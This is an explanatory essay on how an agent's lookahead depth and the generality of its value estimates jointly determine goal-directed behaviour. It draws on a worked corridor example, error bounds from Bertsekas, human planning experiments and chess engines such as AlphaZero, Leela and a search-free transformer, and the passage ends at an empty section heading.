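# How lookahead depth and evaluator generality combine to produce goal-directedness

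## Agents that look ahead a few steps and then estimate

Many agents decide what to do by simulating a few steps ahead and estimating how good the resulting situation would be. A chess player works out a handful of moves and judges the position they lead to. A controller in a chemical plant works out its next several adjustments and roughly scores the state the plant would then be in. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) treats these as one design, which control engineers and builders of game programs developed largely separately. The engineers call it model predictive control, and the idea goes back to the 1960s and 1970s. Among game programs, TD-Gammon, a backgammon player of the 1990s, looked one or two moves ahead. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, follows selected lines of chess play much further.

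Whether such an agent pursues a goal coherently, and keeps pursuing it when circumstances change, depends heavily on how far it looks ahead and on the range of situations in which its estimate is accurate. These two factors are easy to confuse because an improvement in either can hide a weakness in the other.

Agents have to stop searching early because there are too many possible plans to evaluate. An agent with only two possible actions at each step has about a million plans of twenty steps, and most agents have more than two actions. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a review of research on animals and people, point out that no physical system could do the computation needed to evaluate the full tree of possible futures. Full search, in which an agent looks for plans over everything it knows, as far ahead as matters, and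 picks the best by one objective, is therefore an idealization. Real agents explore only part of the tree and need some substitute for evaluating the rest.

### The formula and its two axes

Suppose an agent considers a plan of d actions. Its world model, which is its means of predicting what follows from an action, supplies the situations s₁ to s_d that the plan would lead through and the rewards r₁ to r_d that it would bring. A second component, the evaluator, scores the situation at which the simulation stops. The plan's total is then:

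score = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … + γ^(d−1)·r_d + γ^d·V̂(s_d)

The number d is the lookahead depth. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; at 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay. V̂ is the evaluator, very often a learned value function, which estimates the total future reward from a situation. The hat marks it as an estimate. V without the hat is the exact value function, the total an agent would collect from a situation if it acted optimally from then on.

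After comparing its plans, the agent takes the first action of the best one, discards the rest of that plan, and plans again from the resulting state. Many game programs add a policy prior, a learned guess at which actions are worth considering, to focus the simulation on a few promising lines. Such a program searches some lines more deeply than others. The depth of TD-Gammon is even harder to specify. Dice make the number of possible backgammon positions grow very fast with each move, so the 1996 version compared moves carefully over only a short lookahead and then played out many sample games with a quick one-step player. Bertsekas describes these playouts as a substitute for long lookahead.

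These agents vary in lookahead depth and in evaluator generality, the range of situations and goals over which the evaluator's scores are accurate. Generality is different from the degree of accuracy within that range. A value function can be exact in the circumstances where it was learned but useless elsewhere, like a tide table that is right to the minute for one harbour but useless for the next one along the coast.

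The extremes of lookahead depth and evaluator generality give four kinds of agent. A shallow agent with a narrow evaluator acts well where it learned its scores, but elsewhere it follows them even when they are wrong. A shallow agent with a general evaluator relies on broad judgment with little calculation, and it adapts to a change only as far as its scores do. A deep agent with a narrow evaluator can discover whatever is within reach of its simulation, but beyond that it depends on scores that may be wrong. AlphaZero playing chess is an agent of this kind, at least when one considers situations outside chess, where its evaluator is useless. A deep agent with a general evaluator comes closest to full search.

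### Why depth is not the same as farsightedness

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still act on distant rewards, so lookahead depth does not measure how much an agent cares about the distant future. The exact value function V satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation equals the best available sum of the next reward and γ times the value of the situation that follows. An agent that simulates a single step and scores the result with the exact V therefore chooses an optimal action, however distant the rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still carries 37 percent of its weight, and a one-step agent with exact scores will set out towards it.

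An agent that simulates twenty steps and then scores every situation at zero is indifferent to anything that happens after step twenty, even though it searches deeply. An agent's choices take into account the time span it simulates plus any further span its evaluator covers, and the evaluator usually covers far more.

An evaluator gets this reach from training, which may itself involve looking ahead. In *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2026) train evaluators for shortest-path problems. The usual method corrects a situation's score using its best neighbour. They instead run a search of limited length from each situation and correct its score using the path to the search's edge with the lowest total of steps taken plus the old score at the end. The evaluator therefore stores the results of lookahead done during training, which an observer would miss by counting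 only the steps simulated at the moment of action.

If exact scores make deeper lookahead unnecessary, then deeper lookahead helps only by compensating for errors in the scores. The scores are most likely to be badly wrong when the world has changed since the agent learned them. That is also when we can find out whether the agent is pursuing a goal at all.

### Three tests of goal-directedness

Here, goal-directedness means acting to bring about an outcome, and changing the action when the outcome's value or the way to reach it changes. We can test for it by changing either one and seeing whether the agent's behaviour adapts. This is a stricter standard than describing the agent as if it had a goal, which proves little. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) observes that any system with inputs and outputs can be described that way, even a rock, whose goal would be to roll downhill.

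Psychologists have long tested whether an action is goal-directed or habitual by making its outcome worthless. An animal learns to perform an action for food, and the experimenters then make sure it is no longer hungry and watch whether it keeps performing the action. Stopping indicates that the action was directed at the food rather than a habit. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. Experimenters train the agent by consequences, then make the outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless. The test phase gives no feedback, because with feedback the agent could learn a new response by trial and error, and the experimenters would be measuring how fast it learns.

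A second test changes the route to the outcome, most simply by blocking a familiar path. This fits the criterion of Miller and colleagues, who count behaviour as goal-directed when an animal changes its action after the link between action and outcome has changed. The remaining test puts the agent in an unfamiliar setting where the same outcome is still available. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does something similar with a language model that moves around a grid. It varies the environment in controlled ways and adds tasks with several goals. It also decodes the model's beliefs about the grid and its multi-step plans from its internal activity, because an agent that fails a behavioural test may be pursuing the goal but lack the skill to reach it.

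A neural network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban illustrates the last two tests. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed this network, which had learned the game by trial and error and had no search procedure in its design. They found that it stores future moves in particular parts of its internal state, extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and puts negative values where an obstacle stands. The negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few moves, which lets another route form. When the researchers erased what the path-storing parts carried over from one step to the next, the network's solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other parts lowered it by 10.5 percent. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level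 after the researchers multiplied the strength of its path-extending connections by 1.4. A system can therefore look ahead without being designed to, and how far it looks can depend on details unrelated to its goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and identifies problems both with inferring it from behaviour and with looking for it in the mechanism. This objection partly applies to the three tests, since the experimenter has to name an outcome before making it worthless or blocking the way to it. The tests are much better for refuting the claim that an agent is pursuing a given outcome than for finding a goal nobody thought of.

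*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness differently, as how fully an agent uses the capabilities it has. Its scale runs from 0, for random performance, to 1, for the performance expected if the agent fully used its relevant capabilities on the task. An agent with a short lookahead could therefore score 1 while failing all three tests, provided the short lookahead counts as a limit on its capabilities rather than a failure to use them. The tests are more useful here because the aim is to predict what an agent will do after circumstances change.

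### A corridor in which the reward moves

A small example lets the reader check all this with a pocket calculator. A corridor has eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10, and the agent starts on square 4. At each step it moves one square left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the goal square gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

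The evaluator learned the exact score of each square while the reward was on square 10. An agent that starts n steps from the reward collects it on the nth step, so its starting square scores 0.9^(n−1). Square 9 therefore scores 1, square 8 scores 0.9, and square 4 scores 0.9^5, or 0.590. Square 10 scores 0 because every run ended there, with no reward left to collect.

Now the reward moves to square 0. The agent's world model is up to date, so it will predict the reward correctly if the simulation reaches that square, but the evaluator still has its old scores. For each direction, the table below gives the best score available to a plan whose first step goes that way.

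| Lookahead depth | Best plan starting right | Best plan starting left | The agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.478 | right |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.478 | right |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.478 | right |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.729 | left |

At depth 1, a step right leads to square 5, which scores 0.9^4, or 0.590 after discounting for the step. A step left leads to square 3, and its discounted score is 0.9^7, or 0.478. Simulating two or three steps changes nothing, because no square within reach holds the reward and the old scores rise steadily to the right, so a plan that starts with a step left can do no better than turn back. At depth 4, the simulation reaches square 0, where the agent gets a reward of 1 on the fourth step, worth 0.9^3, or 0.729. That is more than 0.590, so the agent walks to the reward's new location.

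The shallower agents head for the old reward, but the depth-1 agent never settles there. Its world model correctly predicts no reward on square 10, while the old scores still peak on square 9, so it steps back and forth between squares 8 and 9 indefinitely. It fails the outcome devaluation test, although its walk had looked steadily purposeful until then.

Reaching the true reward in simulation is not always enough, because the reward must also outweigh the stale scores. If it had been worth 0.8 at its new place, the depth-4 plan to the left would have scored 0.583, just below the 0.590 for going right, and the agent would have gone right. To go left, it would have needed depth 6, where the simulation reaches square 10 and shows that it is empty.

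More depth can also make an agent less coherent for a while, meaning that its choices across situations fit the pursuit of one stable set of goals less well. Suppose the reward of 1 is back on square 0 and the depth-4 agent starts on square 5 instead of square 4. The new reward is now five steps away, too far for the simulation to reach, so the agent goes right. It heads for the new reward from squares 1 to 4 and for the old location from square 5 onwards, so no single destination explains all its choices. At depth 10, it heads for square 0 from anywhere in the corridor. The depth-1 agent was nearly as consistent, but it headed for the old location, which no longer held a reward.

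A more general evaluator solves the same problem without extra depth. Suppose the evaluator takes the goal as an input, has learned from runs with the reward in many different places, and scores a square n steps from the stated goal at 0.9^(n−1). If the stated goal is square 0, then at depth 1 from square 4, a step left scores 0.9 × 0.9², or 0.729, and a step right scores 0.9 × 0.9^4, or 0.590. The agent goes left, as it would from any other square. However, somebody or something must supply the right goal. If the input were still "square 10", the agent would behave exactly like the narrow one. Miller and colleagues describe an intermediate design, in which an agent stores which situations tend to follow each situation, and so keeps some of the flexibility of planning without simulating anything when it acts.

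### A wall across the direct route

The goal-reading evaluator makes errors too, because it learned in an open corridor and its scores depend only on distance, ignoring walls. Suppose a wall separates squares 3 and 2, and a side passage of three squares leaves the corridor at square 4, runs alongside squares 4, 3 and 2, and rejoins the corridor at square 2. With the agent on square 4 and the reward on square 0, the detour takes six steps, while the direct route took four before the wall was added. The evaluator treats each side square as one step further from the goal than the corridor square beside it.

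A one-step agent chooses between square 3, which is three steps from the goal in a straight line, and the first square of the side passage, which is five. It scores them 0.729 and 0.590, so it steps to square 3. From there it can go back to square 4, which scores 0.656, or walk into the wall and stay where it is, which scores 0.729. It therefore keeps walking into the wall.

An agent with depth 4 takes the side passage. Four steps through it bring the agent to square 2, beyond the wall, which scores 0.9, or 0.590 after discounting over four steps. The best plan on the near side is to go to square 3 and stay there until the four steps are up, which is worth 0.9^4 × 0.9², or 0.531. Depth 2 is too shallow for the agent to choose the side passage, and at depth 3 the two plans tie.

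The agent only had to look far enough past the wall to reach a square whose score was accurate and higher than the inflated scores on the near side, not all the way to the goal. The same thing happens in a longer corridor of forty squares with no wall, where the agent starts on square 25, the reward is on square 0, and the evaluator has scores only for squares 0 to 10 and gives 0 everywhere else. Up to depth 14, every plan scores 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. At depth 15, the simulation reaches square 10, which has a small positive score, so the agent moves toward the reward even though its simulation stops ten squares short of it. If the evaluator had learned a rule about distance instead of a list of eleven scores, the agent would have needed only depth 1.

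How far ahead an agent needs to look depends on the distance to the nearest reliable score. After the reward was moved, the narrow evaluator's scores had the wrong gradient along the whole corridor, so only a lookahead that reached the reward itself could correct the error.

### How much error a given depth can absorb

A general result puts an exchange rate on this trade. Suppose the world model is correct, the agent searches all plans of length d, and the evaluator's score is nowhere off by more than ε. How much reward can the agent lose, compared with acting optimally? The answer, which Bertsekas (2022), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, states in compact form, is at most

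2·γ^d·ε / (1 − γ)

The agent simulates d steps and then uses the evaluator to score the result. The simulated rewards are correct, so the only error in a plan's total comes from this final score, and discounting multiplies that error by γ^d. If the score is off by at most ε, the agent's best total for each possible first action differs from that action's true value by at most γ^d·ε.

In a single choice, the agent picks a wrong action only if that action looks at least as good as the right one. At worst, the agent overestimates the wrong action by γ^d·ε and underestimates the right one by the same amount, so the true difference between them is at most 2·γ^d·ε.

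Finally, the agent may make a mistake of this size at every step. If L is the largest total loss from any starting point, then L is at most the loss from the present choice plus the discounted loss from later choices: L ≤ 2·γ^d·ε + γ·L. Solving for L gives the bound.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 18 at depth 1, about 7 at depth 10, and 2.4 at depth 20. Each further step of lookahead multiplies the bound by 0.9, while halving the evaluator's error halves it. Since 0.9 raised to the power 6.6 is about one half, halving the error lowers the bound as much as about 6.6 more steps of lookahead. This number grows as distant rewards matter more, reaching 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

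These are worst-case figures, and they can be very loose. If each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9, no agent can collect more than 10 in total, so a bound of 18 on the loss rules nothing out. The bound drops below 10 only at depth 7. When the reward in the corridor moved from square 10 to square 0, the narrow evaluator's largest error became 0.57. With that error, the bound stays above 1, the most the agent could lose, until depth 24, but depth 10 was enough to make the agent optimal from every square. If the goal-reading evaluator in the open corridor were off by as much as 0.02 on any square, the bound for a one-step agent would be 0.36. The agent would still lose nothing, because errors that small could not make a bad step look as good as a good one.

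Bertsekas notes in the same slides that, for problems with finitely many situations and a discount below 1, the agent is exactly optimal once the evaluator's error is small enough, and the bound is then, in his words, "way off". His 2024 paper shows that a lookahead step works like a step of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated linear approximation. If the evaluator is already fairly good, the agent's loss therefore shrinks faster than in proportion to the evaluator's error. *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control* (Li, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2022) proves tighter bounds for a class of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. For evaluators that err on the pessimistic side in a particular way, one of these bounds grows with the square of the evaluator's error, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. Such results suggest that improving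 the evaluator helps even more than the simple formula implies, but only when its scores are already close to the true values. When the scores are far off, as they may be after circumstances change, the simple formula is a better guide to how large the loss could be.

The formula also assumes a correct world model, which few agents have outside board games. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) derives a bound with a term for the model's errors, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) writes the term out in full. The model's error at each step is the largest difference between the probability it assigns to an event and the true probability. With a discount of 0.9, step rewards between 0 and 1 and evaluator scores of at most 10, a model error of 1 percent per step adds 1.8 to the bound at every depth. Looking further ahead therefore reduces the harm from a bad evaluator but does not reduce this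 term. The evaluator's part of the bound is also smaller than in the simple formula, about 1.1 at depth 10 instead of 7, because the proof lets the agent carry out its planned steps without replanning and so includes the evaluator's error once per plan instead of once per step. Replanning is still useful because it lets an agent respond when the world differs from its predictions, and Bertsekas considers it a main advantage of the whole design when the problem itself changes.

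For questions about goals, the bound's most serious omission is that ε doesn't separate accuracy from generality. ε is the evaluator's largest error in any situation, including ones the agent will never enter. In the corridor, the narrow evaluator's error was zero when it finished learning and 0.57 when the reward moved, although none of its scores had changed. The bound also doesn't distinguish between different behaviors that lose the same amount. From square 4, the agent that went to the old reward lost 0.729, and an agent that stood still would have lost just as much.

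## People who plan part of the way and rely on habit for the rest

*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people combine planning and habit, which psychologists have mostly described as two systems competing to control an action. Planning means working out consequences from knowledge of how the world behaves, while habit means repeating actions that have been rewarded before. In the proposed account, called plan-until-habit, a person simulates a few steps and then uses habit as the evaluator, taking its stored value for the point where the simulation stops. At depth 0 the person acts on habit alone, and with enough depth the person no longer uses habit.

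Earlier experiments could hardly have detected people mixing planning with habit, because their tasks were too short to allow anything but pure planning or pure habit. Keramati and colleagues therefore added a stage to the task.

### A three-stage task with a moving reward

Each trial began with a choice between two images, A and B. A led to state X with probability 0.7 and to state Y with probability 0.3, and B had the reverse probabilities. X and Y each offered two more images, and each of these led to one of four end states with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The common transitions from X led to end states 1 and 2, and those from Y led to 3 and 4, but a rare transition could lead to the other pair. Only one end state held a reward at any time, and the reward moved to another end state after about five trials, so learned habits soon went out of date.

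Suppose a participant chooses A and arrives at X, as usual. A rare transition then leads to end state 3, where the participant finds the reward. What will the participant choose first on the next trial?

A participant acting on pure habit chooses A again because choosing A was followed by a reward. A participant using plan-until-habit also chooses A, but because the reward has raised the stored value of the choice made at X, and a one-step simulation shows that A usually leads to X. A participant who plans all the way sees that end state 3 is easier to reach from Y, and so switches to B. B is the better choice because, with the best follow-up, it leads to end state 3 on 58 percent of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 42 percent for A.

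The predictions differ again if the rare transition comes first, so that A unexpectedly leads to Y, and the usual transition from Y then leads to the reward in end state 3. Pure habit still favours A, although A usually doesn't lead to Y. Plan-until-habit now favours B, because Y's stored value has risen and B usually leads to Y. Full planning also favours B. The table shows each strategy's predicted choice after a rewarded trial, for every combination of transitions.

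| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Pure habit | Plan-until-habit | Pure planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Common, then rare | repeat | repeat | switch |
| Rare, then common | repeat | switch | switch |
| Rare, then rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

Plan-until-habit goes wrong exactly when the second transition was rare, because it credits the reward to the middle state the participant passed through, even if the reward is easier to reach from the other middle state.

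A person who simulated one step and then stopped, without estimating what lay beyond it, would have no basis for choosing in this task. Neither X nor Y holds a reward, so A and B would both score zero, whatever had happened on the previous trial. The agent in the forty-square corridor had the same problem when its simulation reached no square with a score. Some earlier models of human planning cut off the search in this way. Keramati and colleagues could rule them out here because participants' choices depended on the previous trial's transitions.

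### What time pressure changed

The participants were 30 London university students in two groups of 15. One group had 2 seconds for each choice and completed 350 trials. The other had 700 milliseconds and completed 500.

Both groups showed the pattern of pure planning. The hurried group also showed the plan-until-habit pattern, after both rewarded and unrewarded trials. In the group with more time, that pattern was statistically clear only after unrewarded trials, perhaps because there were fewer rewarded trials to analyse. Keramati and colleagues then fitted every combination of the three strategies to the choices. For the first choice of a trial, the best fit in both groups was a mixture of pure planning and plan-until-habit, with no pure habit. Plan-until-habit had more weight in the hurried group, so having less time made people's planning shallower.

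At the second choice, only one step remained, so a participant could either plan it or rely on habit. Habit had a weight of 0.37 in the group with more time and 0.59 in the hurried group. Within each group, participants who relied more on plan-until-habit at the first choice also relied more on habit at the second, which suggests that some people generally plan less far ahead than others.

The groups were small, with 15 people each, and the effect of time was estimated by comparing different people. In one comparison, which looked at choices after unrewarded trials, the plan-until-habit pattern was no stronger in the hurried group. Nobody observed the planning itself, so a fitted mixture could describe a person who blends two depths in every choice, or one who plans to the end on some trials and stops halfway on others.

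Habit may also influence which futures people simulate, as a policy prior influences which moves a game program searches. *How Habit Learning Guides Planning* reports an experiment in which people planning routes through a maze used learned habits much as a Bayesian model predicts.

### How far ahead people look in a board game

The three-stage task allows at most two steps of planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game that allows much deeper planning. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible positions, not counting finished games. Researchers have since tested language models on it too.

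To infer how people search from the moves they make, the researchers built a program that plays in a humanlike way. Its evaluator counts simple patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a free square to complete the line, and gives each kind a weight. The program scores the possible moves, discards those well below the best, and then repeatedly extends whichever line of play currently looks best for both sides. After each extension, it has a fixed chance of stopping. It also overlooks patterns at random, so, like people, it sometimes misses an obvious win. The researchers adjusted the program's ten settings to match each person's moves as closely as possible, then took the average length of the line it considered best for both players as that person's planning depth.

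The lookahead depth was 4 to 6 moves, counting both players' moves. At depth 4, a person considers two moves of their own and two replies.

Eye tracking of ten players gives the method some independent support, because the squares they looked at overlapped considerably with those the program searched (a correlation of 0.54). The depth figure is probably too high to take literally. It exceeds both what participants reported and what earlier studies found. The program often keeps searching after its decision is settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower depths. Errors in its scores also accumulate along each line, so in effect it plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones only loosely. Comparisons of depth between people, or between one person's sessions, are more reliable than the figure itself. Stronger players searched deeper under all 22 variants of the program for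 which the researchers checked this.

In one experiment, 30 people played a game over five sessions. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their evaluation got slightly worse, judged by how well the fitted scores agreed with the outcomes under perfect play. The group gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, while the change in evaluation lowered the rating by about 7 points.

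Among 1,000 users of a mobile phone version who had each played at least 100 games, planning depth rose by a little under one move, and the quality of their evaluation also improved. Their scores started below those of the laboratory players and rose to roughly the level at which the laboratory players began. Four-in-a-row has few patterns to learn, so people may soon run out of ways to improve their evaluation. The researchers expect knowledge of positions to contribute more to expertise in chess or Go.

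Time limits changed search depth here too, this time within individuals. Thirty participants played games with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, chosen at random for each game. Their estimated depth was about 0.6 moves greater with the longest limit than with the shortest, but they played no better. They also overlooked more patterns with 20 seconds, which the researchers think cancelled the benefit of the deeper search.

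### Playing a game for the first time

People who have never played a game have no habits for it. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied what they do instead, using 121 board games and more than 1,000 participants. Nearly all the games were new to the participants but of a familiar kind, in which players place pieces on a grid and try to make a line. The games differed in their boards, the number of moves per turn and the conditions for winning.

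In the experiment on actual play, 302 people played a selection of the games, each of them once. The model that best predicted their moves looks one step ahead and scores each resulting position by how far the move advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. Anyone who has read the rules could work out these scores. A deeper model predicted the moves less well. It searches about five moves ahead with a more refined evaluator, and is based on the kind of model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to practised players. In a mixture of the one-step model, the deeper model and random play, the one-step model accounted for more than half of the moves in 32 of 41 games and for 243 of the 302 players.

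These novices resemble the corridor agent that took its goal as an input. Their evaluator is crude, but they can apply it to a new game as soon as they know what counts as winning, so they can pursue a new goal immediately with almost no lookahead. The one-step model fitted less well for tic-tac-toe, which everyone knew, and for some unusual games, including ones in which completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, deeper models fitted about as well as the one-step model, perhaps because people find it easier or more worthwhile to look further when fewer moves remain.

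Another 238 people judged how a game was likely to turn out after seeing only its rules and an empty board. A model in which people imagine about six whole games, with both sides choosing moves by one-step lookahead, best explained their judgements. TD-Gammon's playouts worked in much the same way. The one-step model explained 81 percent of the variation in judgements between games, about as much as is possible given how much people disagree, while the deep model explained 65 percent. The deep model differs in both its search and its evaluator, so its poorer fit doesn't by itself show that people search shallowly. But Collins and colleagues also changed the depth alone, and the fit to these judgements again got worse.

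One group of researchers finds that beginners look one move ahead, while the other finds a depth of 4 to 6. The players differed in experience, since even the first laboratory session of four-in-a-row included half an hour of play, while participants in the newer study played each game only once. The two groups also used different models and measured depth differently. Both find that people search deeper as they become familiar with a game.

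### When another step is worth the time

*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) offers one explanation of why depth varies in this way. It weighs the benefit of each further step of simulation against the time the step takes, which the agent could have spent earning rewards. The benefit is the chance that the step will change the decision for the better.

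Suppose an agent estimates that one plan is worth 10 and another 9, but the score at the end of the second plan is uncertain. One more step of simulation would reveal that the second plan is worth either 12 or 6, with equal probability. Half the time the agent would switch plans and gain 2, and otherwise it would keep the first plan and lose nothing. Looking further is therefore worth 1 on average. If habit had already supplied a more exact score, and the further step could only reveal 10.5 or 7.5, looking would be worth 0.25. If the possible values were 9.5 and 8.5, it would be worth nothing, because neither would change the decision. Sezener and colleagues do this calculation with bell-shaped distributions for the uncertain scores. At each stage their agent extends the plan for which looking further is worth most, and it stops when even that is worth less than the time it would take.

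Under a time limit, such an agent plans fewer steps and switches to habit sooner, as the hurried students did. The scheme also explains why people tend to stop thinking through a plan that begins with a large loss, because further simulation is unlikely to show that the plan is the best one. It predicts that planning becomes gradually shallower with training, because stored scores become more exact and checking them helps less. Consistent with this, animals shift from goal-directed to habitual behaviour over long training.

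The four-in-a-row players, by contrast, searched deeper with practice. The same scheme can explain this if practice makes each step of the search faster. Experienced players were better than novices at reconstructing the important patterns on a board from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this sharper perception lets them evaluate more positions per second. The players' evaluation also did not improve in the laboratory, so checking it was as useful as before. This explanation is untested. Sezener and colleagues ran only simulations, and they say direct experiments are needed to show whether people really decide this way.

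If lookahead depth varies with practice and the time available, so does goal-directedness, and a person can be more goal-directed in one choice than in the next. This complicates tests that change an outcome's value or the route to it. Someone who fails such a test with 700 milliseconds to answer might pass it with 2 seconds, even though they want the same thing and know just as much about how to get it.

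## Chess programs: what deeper search and a better evaluator are each worth

Researchers can set how far ahead a chess program looks, whereas they can only infer this for a person. They can also turn off the search, let the evaluator choose moves on its own, and measure the loss in rating points. They can therefore measure unusually precisely how much lookahead a better evaluator can replace, at least while the aim of the game stays the same.

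### Three designs

The oldest successful design pairs a very large search with a quick, simple evaluator. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to examine more than 100 million positions a second and scored them by rules its engineers wrote and tuned. Stockfish, an open-source program that has led computer chess for much of the past decade, also follows this design. It reduces the number of positions it must search by alpha-beta pruning, which drops a line of play as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than one already found.

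AlphaZero examines far fewer positions and evaluates each one with a large neural network. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called the policy prior, and a value between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program then runs many simulations, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows promising moves to a position not yet scored, then uses the network's value for that position to update the estimates for every position along the way. These estimates guide the next simulation. After the last one, the program plays the move it explored most often. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, uses the same design.

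According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero won their match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The programs ran on different hardware with unequal computing power, but AlphaZero's better evaluator and better choice of lines clearly made up for examining almost 900 times fewer positions. In 2020, Stockfish's developers also gave up search speed for a better evaluator by adding a small neural network. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, this roughly halved the program's speed but made it at least 80 Elo points stronger. A player with an 80-point lead scores about 61 percent against the weaker player.

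Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess player that does no explicit search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced about 15 billion scores and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the scores. When it plays, the program scores every legal move and picks the best. All the lookahead happened earlier, when Stockfish produced the training scores.

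### Ratings with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which some of the programs also played with their search switched off. In the table, "evaluator alone" means that the program scored the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best score. For AlphaZero and Leela, "with search" means 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Policy prior alone | Evaluator alone | With search |
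|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | – | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | – | – | 2935 |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's strength and 440 to Leela's. Without search, Leela was 426 points stronger than AlphaZero, so its better evaluator added nearly as much as 400 simulations of search. Leela still gained almost as much from search as AlphaZero did, so its evaluator's scores, though much better, were far from exact.

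The two Stockfish entries had about the same total time, because a typical position has around 30 legal moves. The program was 224 points weaker when it divided that time evenly among the moves than when it could concentrate on those it evaluated as promising. A program's strength therefore depends on how it distributes its search as well as how much it searches.

Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between programs that differ in training and in the information they receive. Comparing a program with and without its own search is safer. But this comparison is of little use for measuring speed, because Leela scored the legal moves one at a time when it ran without search, and so took about 117 milliseconds per position in both conditions.

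The transformer's rating rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2299 with 270 million, still 412 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores. Ruoss and colleagues are unsure whether an even larger network would close the gap. Leela's developers have since had better results with networks designed for chess. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a Leela network called BT4 plays at grandmaster level using only its policy prior.

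Such players may still look ahead inside the network, as the Sokoban player did. A transformer processes a position in successive layers, each of which could in principle carry a calculation one step further. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers with the total number of parameters fixed, performance stopped improving at around 16 layers. This is consistent with limited internal lookahead, but it could equally be because deeper networks are harder to train.

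### Where the player without search fails

The transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 in games mostly against other programs. The two ratings may not be comparable, because people and programs rarely play each other. Strong human players who studied its games found that most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder, such as a bishop capture that lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. These blunders probably also explain part of the gap, because people often miss such mistakes, while a program that searches exploits them reliably.

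The transformer, which did not search, also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a score of 100 percent, however many moves it took. Several moves therefore tied for the best score in an overwhelming position, and the program could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and make no progress. Sometimes it drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by relying on Stockfish, which does search, to complete the win whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 percent.

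The one-step corridor agent dithered because its scores were outdated. Here an agent could dither even with correct scores, because all the tied moves keep a win available. A one-step agent with exact scores is sure to make progress only if quicker wins score higher than slower ones, which a discount below 1 ensures. Without a discount, the agent can keep a win available forever and never take it. Search solves this when it finds a checkmate and the program follows that line.

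Draws by repetition caused a related problem. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the transformer's input is only the current position, so it cannot tell whether that position has occurred before. The researchers added a check for moves that would immediately complete a repetition, but the program still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

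Search also has weaknesses that a good evaluator can cover. In a fortress, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can never break. A search that stops after 30 moves shows only that the stronger side still has its extra pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a Leela network finding the only move that reaches such a draw and correctly scoring the position as drawn. Recognising a fortress by search alone could take hundreds more steps of lookahead, compared with the few more that a tactical trap may need.

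### A language model that predicts the rules and the scores

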